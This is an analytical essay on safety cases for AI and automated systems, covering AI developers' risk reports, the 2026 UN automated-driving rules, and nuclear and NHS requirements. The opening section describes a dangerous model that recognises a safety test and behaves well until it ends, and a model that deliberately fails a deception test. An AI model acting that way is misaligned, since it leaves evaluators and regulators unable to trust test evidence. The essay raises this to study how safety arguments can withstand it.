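Some AI safety researchers think developers should not have borrowed the method at all. Safety engineers mostly work on complicated machines whose parts they understand and which fail by accident. Many of the disasters AI developers fear would be caused deliberately, by a person misusing the model or by the model itself. Preventing them may have more in common with guarding against a dishonest employee than with preventing aircraft accidents. Security cases exist, but engineers have much less experience with them than with safety cases.

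The objection is strongest against test results. Suppose a harmless model passes a safety test 99 per cent of the time and a dangerous one passes 20 per cent of the time. A pass then has a weight of about 0.66 as evidence that the model is harmless, by the formula Bloomfield and Rushby discuss. If the dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well until it ends, it also passes 99 per cent of the time. A pass then has zero weight, however often the developer repeats the test.

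Defenders reply that an author can make an argument that would hold even if the model had harmful goals, as DeepMind's would. But such an argument still needs evidence about what the model can do, and a model skilled enough at deception might deliberately fail a test of deception. The author therefore also has to argue that the tests measured the model's full ability, or find evidence the model could not have influenced.

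Another reply is that if nobody can write a convincing safety case for a powerful model, then nobody knows it is safe, and a regulator or board should hear that before release. Sceptics doubt that this would stop a company whose competitors were about to release something similar, and would prefer the company to publish what it knows about the dangers. Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, also worries that asking researchers to argue for safety will distort their judgement, much as Leveson feared in other industries. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so it should not be written just to reassure.

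The adversary objection is a good reason to distrust easy tests and to involve people who know how attackers think, but a less convincing reason to abandon claims, arguments and evidence. Someone guarding against a dishonest employee also has to explain why the precautions are sufficient. The zero in the calculation above came from asking how well the evidence supported the claim.

### What developers and institutes publish

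Anthropic published the first company framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These frameworks are policies rather than safety cases, because they describe how a company intends to assess and reduce risk but contain no argument about a particular system.

Other publications contain some of the necessary parts:

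| Publication | Argument that the risk is acceptable | Evidence | Defined system, use and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's system card, which describes a model's risks and safeguards | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| An institute's test report | No | Yes | Partial |
| An institute's template or sketch | Yes | Mostly illustrative | No |
| DeepMind's scheming safety case | Yes | Yes | Incomplete |

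The public institutes have worked on both evidence and argument, but usually separately. Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has published several templates and sketches. With its American counterpart, it also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, covering biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. Habli and colleagues cite those tests as evidence that a safety case could include. By themselves, the tests resemble the fault trees that Kelly found included in safety cases without any explanation of what the trees showed.

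Anthropic's current policy centres on risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a chapter that sets rules for the reports' contents, publication and external review. The research organisation GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It added that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

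In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened the review process by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the chapter on risk reports and covers redactions and reviewers' access. The trust's approval is a useful check on a company that selects its own reviewers, but a weaker one than having a regulator select them.

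A risk report is a safety case, even if it isn't called one, if it defines the system and its uses and argues from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A report that describes the dangers and leaves readers to judge them is not a safety case, but it may be more honest than a weak argument for safety. Even a good risk report about catastrophes would lack most of what the airport's contractor needs.

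Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, recommend that developers supply safety cases for their models as components that customers could build into their own safety cases. They report that developers do not yet do this. To find out what a customer would need, they imagined a robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and used DeepMind's safety case as a possible component. The exercise raised questions that a model's developer could hardly answer, such as what to do about suspect code in robots already sold.

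They would also require the person approving the system to show that they understand it by explaining the argument, predicting what would happen in new situations and saying what they do not grasp. They have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

Without a component safety case, the airport's contractor has to rely on evidence it can produce itself. It could collect a few hundred recorded requests, including some with misleading signs, and have experienced assistants agree on which answers would be dangerous. It could then run the model on these requests whenever the supplier or the instructions change. The airport would still have to show that the bus stays safe after a wrong answer, for example by pointing to the conventional program that limits its speed.

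## What do regulators now ask for?

The airport's bus now crosses a public road, so its manufacturer has to satisfy vehicle regulators as well as the airport. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum that writes common vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules require manufacturers to submit a safety case for these vehicles.

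### One set of requirements, two treaties

The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation, made under a 1958 treaty, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The European Union, Japan and South Korea work this way. A Global Technical Regulation, made under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada, is a template that each government can choose to turn into law.

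The binding text, Regulation 185, should take effect at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July, still as a draft, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. In early December 2026, no manufacturer could yet hold an approval under it. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was too early for the binding text.

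### The five duties

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists what a manufacturer must do. The examples in the last column are for the airport's bus.

| Duty | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run processes that cover development, production, use and monitoring, and let the authority audit them | Show who decides whether a software update affects the stopping distance |
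| Credible testing | Justify the simulations, track tests and road tests | Show that simulated rain causes the same camera errors as real rain |
| Safety case | Submit claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk | Argue that the bus stops for people along the whole route |
| Monitoring and reporting | Report critical and significant occurrences in service | Report a collision at the crossing |
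| Data recording | Fit equipment that stores safety-relevant data | Keep a record of what the bus did before the collision |

An audit of the management system shows whether the company has a sensible way of handling updates, while the safety case argues that this particular bus is safe. A company could pass the audit and still submit a poor argument. Haddon-Cave found this with military safety cases, whose auditors checked procedures more carefully than reasoning.

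The testing duty is partly meant to keep manufacturers from relying on unrealistic simulations. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote would require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026).

### Why not a fixed test?

Most vehicle rules rely on pass-or-fail product tests. Japan's delegate told the forum in March that the new rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

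A fixed test would be a poor guide to how the bus drives. An authority might, for example, roll a child-sized dummy into its path. Ten speeds, ten distances, ten kinds of clothing, ten light levels and ten kinds of weather would make 100,000 versions of this test. At five minutes each, running them all would take almost a year, day and night. If the authority published 20 of them, developers could train the detector on those 20.

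British advisers had reached a similar conclusion about low-speed automated vehicles much like the airport's. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), written with the University of York and others for the transport department, advised against prescriptive approval because the technology was changing quickly and there was no standard method of assuring its safety. It proposed that companies submit safety case reports instead. AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, also supports the UN text's focus on performance over prescription.

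The rules still include tests. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes a combination of simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, none of which is sufficient by itself. A few unannounced track tests would be a useful check, because a bus that hit a test dummy would disprove a claim in its safety case, although one that stopped would provide much less information.

One drawback of giving up fixed tests is that two authorities may judge the same safety argument differently. With a fixed test, anyone can see whether a bus hit a dummy, and the result means the same in Tokyo and Berlin.

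### How good is a competent and careful driver?

An automated driving system (ADS) must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this standard as a general concept. Manufacturers should explain how they apply it, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better than another.

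The choice of approach can decide the result. Suppose the bus is travelling at 30 kilometres an hour when a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, and the bus hits the child. One manufacturer compares the bus with an alert human driver who takes a second to react. That driver would travel about 8 metres before braking and another 12 while braking, and so would have hit the child too. By this comparison, the bus did nothing wrong.

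Another manufacturer assumes that a careful driver slows down beside parked vans. At 18 kilometres an hour, the same driver would stop in just over 9 metres, so the bus fails the comparison. The second approach is better here because drivers show their care mostly before an emergency starts. An authority that accepts any well-explained approach should at least ask what speed the manufacturer assumed for the driver.

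### When a safety case is weak or out of date

Under the draft described in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an authority that doubts a safety case may require demonstrations, audits or further tests. Its strongest power is to refuse approval, because the manufacturer then cannot sell the vehicle until it supplies better evidence.

A country that receives a vehicle approved elsewhere is in a weaker position after the approval. Under the 1958 treaty, a country that finds vehicles breaching a regulation can report them to the authority that approved them, and may be able to stop their sale until the manufacturer corrects the problem. This works well when a car has the wrong headlamps, but it is much harder to show that a safety argument no longer holds, especially for a country whose officials never reviewed it. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on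 the competencies of approval authorities also applied to receiving countries, Britain's delegate replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

Software updates are the most likely reason for a safety case to go out of date. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes one-time approval as badly suited to systems that manufacturers keep updating. UN working groups are still discussing how much of an approval should remain valid after a manufacturer retrains a neural network. One of their documents, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment before a controlled release. Under a Dutch proposal of October 2026, authorities would instead check how a company manages its data, models and changes, so that they would not have to approve each updated model again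 (GlobalAutoRegs).

The bus's wheelchair update shows a weakness in the Dutch idea. The engineers followed a reasonable process and still missed the update's effect on the lens monitor, so an authority that checked only the process would have missed it too. But reviewing every retrained model would be slow and might discourage companies from releasing improvements. Agreeing on the permitted changes in advance, as American medical device makers can, seems a better compromise, because each new model must then pass stated tests as well as come from a good process.

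### What has to be reported?

The reporting duty is also meant to reveal problems that have not yet hurt anyone, which are harder to recognise than collisions. A proposed explanation, again summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers cases where a system drives worse than it should within its declared operating context, if this creates an unreasonable risk or goes beyond "expected variability".

What counts as normal depends on what the manufacturer said it expected. If the bus's engineers wrote that they expected 5 late recognitions per 1,000 people, a steady 15 would be well outside the normal range, but if they wrote "some late recognitions", they could call almost any number normal. An authority therefore needs to settle the expected figures when it approves the vehicle. The same proposal would also delete references to an identified reduction in safety margins. This is unfortunate because a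 shrinking margin is one of the few warnings available before a collision.

The European Commission has looked for measurements that could give such warnings. A study it presented in October 2026 applied several to recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead best separated crashes from normal driving. Its score of 0.883 means that it would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

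That would still produce many false alarms. Suppose one trip in 100,000 ended in a crash, and the measurement flagged two-thirds of crashes and a tenth of ordinary trips, which is roughly what such a score allows. It would raise about 15,000 false alarms for every crash it flagged. The measurement would be more useful for comparing fleets or successive software versions than for deciding which trips to investigate.

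### What the rules leave open

Governments began work on a second phase of the rules almost as soon as they had adopted the first. Several of the October 2026 papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs concern problems that the airport would face:

- **Remote help.** Britain proposes agreeing on what "remote assistance" and related terms mean, then possibly setting requirements for how a vehicle behaves when the help it expects does not come. Such a requirement would have been relevant to the San Francisco power cut.
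- **End-to-end driving models.** Japan lists the difficulty of seeing how these models decide, reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. It wants governments to agree on the issues before they write special requirements.
- **Bought-in driving systems.** Britain and its vehicle approval agency consider approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. This could avoid repeated assessments, but a supplier might withhold information, and it might be unclear who was legally responsible.
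- **Handing over to a person.** Canada, the Netherlands and others would require the person to be physically able to reach the controls and to have responded appropriately before the system lets go. If there were too little time for this, the vehicle would have to bring itself to a safe state.

Britain also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them, and that some instructions assess things nobody is required to do. A manufacturer could lawfully satisfy every assessment instruction and leave a requirement untested. The problem looks fixable, but the first approvals may come before governments fix it.

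### Europe, China, Britain and the United States

| Place | Status in early December 2026 | Role of the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 has applied since 2022, and the current version dates from March 2026 | Manufacturers must document that the system is free from unreasonable risk |
| China | GB 44721:2026 applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028 | The standard builds on the draft UN template and adds more detail |
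| Britain | The government has consulted on draft safety principles | Approval will probably follow the UN rules, with separate British licences |
| United States | The government is preparing voluntary guidance | It is one possible chapter |

The EU was early to combine tests with arguments. According to a recital in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), automated driving is so complex that performance tests need to be supplemented by documents from the manufacturer showing that the system stays free from unreasonable risk throughout its life. The regulation applies only to fully automated vehicles, whereas the UN rules also cover cars that sometimes ask a driver to take over. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN Regulation to its approval system soon.

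China's standard is more prescriptive. If a person fails to take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must also switch on its hazard lights and keep automated driving off until the vehicle is restarted. An inspector can check each of these requirements on a test track. But a robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic light for a remote worker's answer has arguably not begun an emergency stop, so such rules might not have cleared San Francisco's streets.

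In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settled part of the question left open by the Law Commission's consultation. The Act requires the safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles* (2026) works towards these aims by identifying how careful and competent drivers behave and by considering safety outcomes. A company could meet the behavioural part and still have a poor crash record, or the reverse, so using both is sensible.

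Under the Act, the authorities will also be able to respond to a bad safety case by suspending or withdrawing a vehicle's authorisation and fining the company, as well as by refusing approval. Giving false safety information or withholding relevant information can be a crime. The offence of withholding information is particularly relevant to safety cases because BAE Systems' representatives did not disclose how many of the Nimrod's hazards remained open. Gardner notes that the government still has to write much of the detailed legislation.

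American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which do not explicitly cover driverless systems. In January 2026, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, asked the public about the UN template in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), including whether the template conflicted with American standards. On 31 July it opened a separate consultation on new voluntary guidance, with about 15 possible chapters, including some on safety cases, remote assistance and emergency responders. Comments are open until 31 July 2027.

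A company could ignore a voluntary chapter, although a company that also sells in Europe would have to write a safety case anyway. NHTSA has more influence over companies that need exemptions from its standards. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) proposes how to handle exemptions for commercial driverless vehicles, and NHTSA could make a good safety case a condition of granting one.

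### AI in a nuclear plant

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, can demand a safety case for AI without a special law. The operator of a nuclear site must justify the safety of anything that affects the plant and control any modification according to how much harm it could do. These duties apply to a neural network as they do to a valve, and so do the claims, arguments and evidence that ONR described in its 2026 guide.

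In 2024, ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published joint advice on AI that distinguishes between systems according to how independently the software acts and how serious its failure would be. Suppose, for example, that an operator wants software to examine photographs of pipe welds for cracks. If an inspector still looks at every photograph, a crack the software misses matters little, and the safety case can be short. Without the inspector, the safety case has to show how often the software misses cracks of a dangerous size and whether the test photographs resemble the plant's own welds.

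AI is unlikely to run the system that shuts a reactor down. For important computer-based safety systems, ONR expects evidence that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage, and separate evidence from independent checks of the finished product. Independent checkers can test a neural network, but its developers would struggle to provide the first kind of evidence because they cannot trace requirements through the network.

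Unlike the airport's contractor, a nuclear operator can keep the same version of its software for years, so it can more easily meet the duty to control modifications. Proposals to use AI will also test ONR's effort to simplify safety cases, because an operator could easily add several hundred pages about training data without explaining any more clearly what happens when the software is wrong.

### AI in the consulting room

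In England, two safety standards require a safety case for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or surgery that uses the product. Each organisation must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer.

This division suits AI well. Suppose a surgery buys software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The manufacturer can measure how often the software mishears a dose, but only the surgery knows that its doctors have ten minutes per patient, that many patients speak through an interpreter, and that the notes feed into its prescribing system. If the manufacturer claims in its safety case that doctors will correct mistakes, the surgery has to find out whether its own doctors read the drafts, because some will not when they are busy.

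In its 2025 guidance on such note-taking software, NHS England expects compliance with both standards and warns that some products will also count as medical devices. Later that year, it told NHS organisations that doctors were widely using non-compliant products, so software was clearly being installed without the required safety case.

The two standards rely heavily on the organisations that have to follow them. No outside authority has to approve a safety case before the software goes into use, whereas under the UN Regulation an authority reviews a vehicle's safety case. A hospital may have one safety officer for dozens of products, some of which change every month. The standards require the right people to answer the right questions, but a small surgery would struggle to challenge a manufacturer's account of a language model.

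### Is the public part of an experiment?

Eriksson (2026) argues that regulators now approve systems while important uncertainty remains, which makes the public part of a continuing experiment. The first claim is plainly true, since a manufacturer cannot measure its vehicles' rate of fatal crashes before release, and the duty to monitor them in service would be pointless if approval had resolved the uncertainty.

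Regulators have always approved things without complete knowledge. They license teenagers who have shown half an hour of competence in a driving test, even though new drivers are known to crash more often than experienced ones. Refusing to approve automated vehicles would leave people exposed to human drivers, who in Waymo's comparison had more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars. But that figure could be measured only after the cars had driven the miles, and it is not evidence about the safety of another company's software.

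The comparison with an experiment is uncomfortable because passengers choose to board the bus, but a pedestrian at the crossing has not consented to anything. Unlike a single new human driver, a faulty update can also affect a whole fleet.

Medical researchers have rules for the same problem. Before a trial begins, they decide which results would stop it. People without a stake in the treatment monitor the data, and the researchers are expected to publish what they find. The UN rules cover part of this by providing for recording data and reporting to authorities. An authority could add the rest by fixing in advance the number of late recognitions or collisions at which a service must stop, and by publishing the reports. Eriksson's objection would then be much weaker, but it would still partly apply because pedestrians cannot opt out.

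### Can the authorities judge these arguments?

Critics also doubt that the authorities have the skills for their new role. Technical agencies that have tested brakes and headlamps for decades now have to judge whether a simulation of a child is realistic enough. The few people who know both safety engineering and data science can usually earn more working for manufacturers than for a public agency.

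Mutual recognition makes this worse. A manufacturer can choose where to apply, and approval in one participating country counts in all of them, so the least demanding authority may end up setting the standard for the rest. A dispute of this kind has already arisen over driver assistance. Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* reports that after the Dutch authority approved Tesla's supervised driving system, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sent the authority detailed questions about the evidence and the monitoring of drivers. The person at the wheel remains responsible for that system, so it does not need the kind of safety case that a driverless bus does. But the other countries had to trust a judgement whose basis they had not seen, as they will under the new rules.

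Europe is also poorly equipped to notice mistaken approvals. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* points out that the EU has no central agency to monitor crashes involving assisted and automated driving. In the United States, manufacturers must report such crashes to NHTSA, which investigates and can order recalls. Avenoso (2026) argues in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that Europe's arrangements for investigation have fallen behind the software. The EU examines vehicles before release but has weak central monitoring afterwards, while the United States does roughly the opposite, so each would benefit from adopting the other's checks.

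Supporters of the UN rules reply that common standards will help authorities as well as companies. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), expects the rules to prevent the fragmented approaches that caused confusion and extra work. A guidance document dated 13 November 2026 covers the structure of a safety case and the evidence manufacturers should provide, and is meant to make authorities apply the rules consistently. In October, governments also started a series of workshops where officials can compare their interpretations.

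Guidance will help an inspector find a missing section, but agencies still need experts in neural networks, whom smaller countries could share. Authorities could also test whether they judge safety cases consistently before any real approval depends on it. Ten of them could each review the same safety case, with a few planted faults, and learn within weeks whether they reach the same decision.
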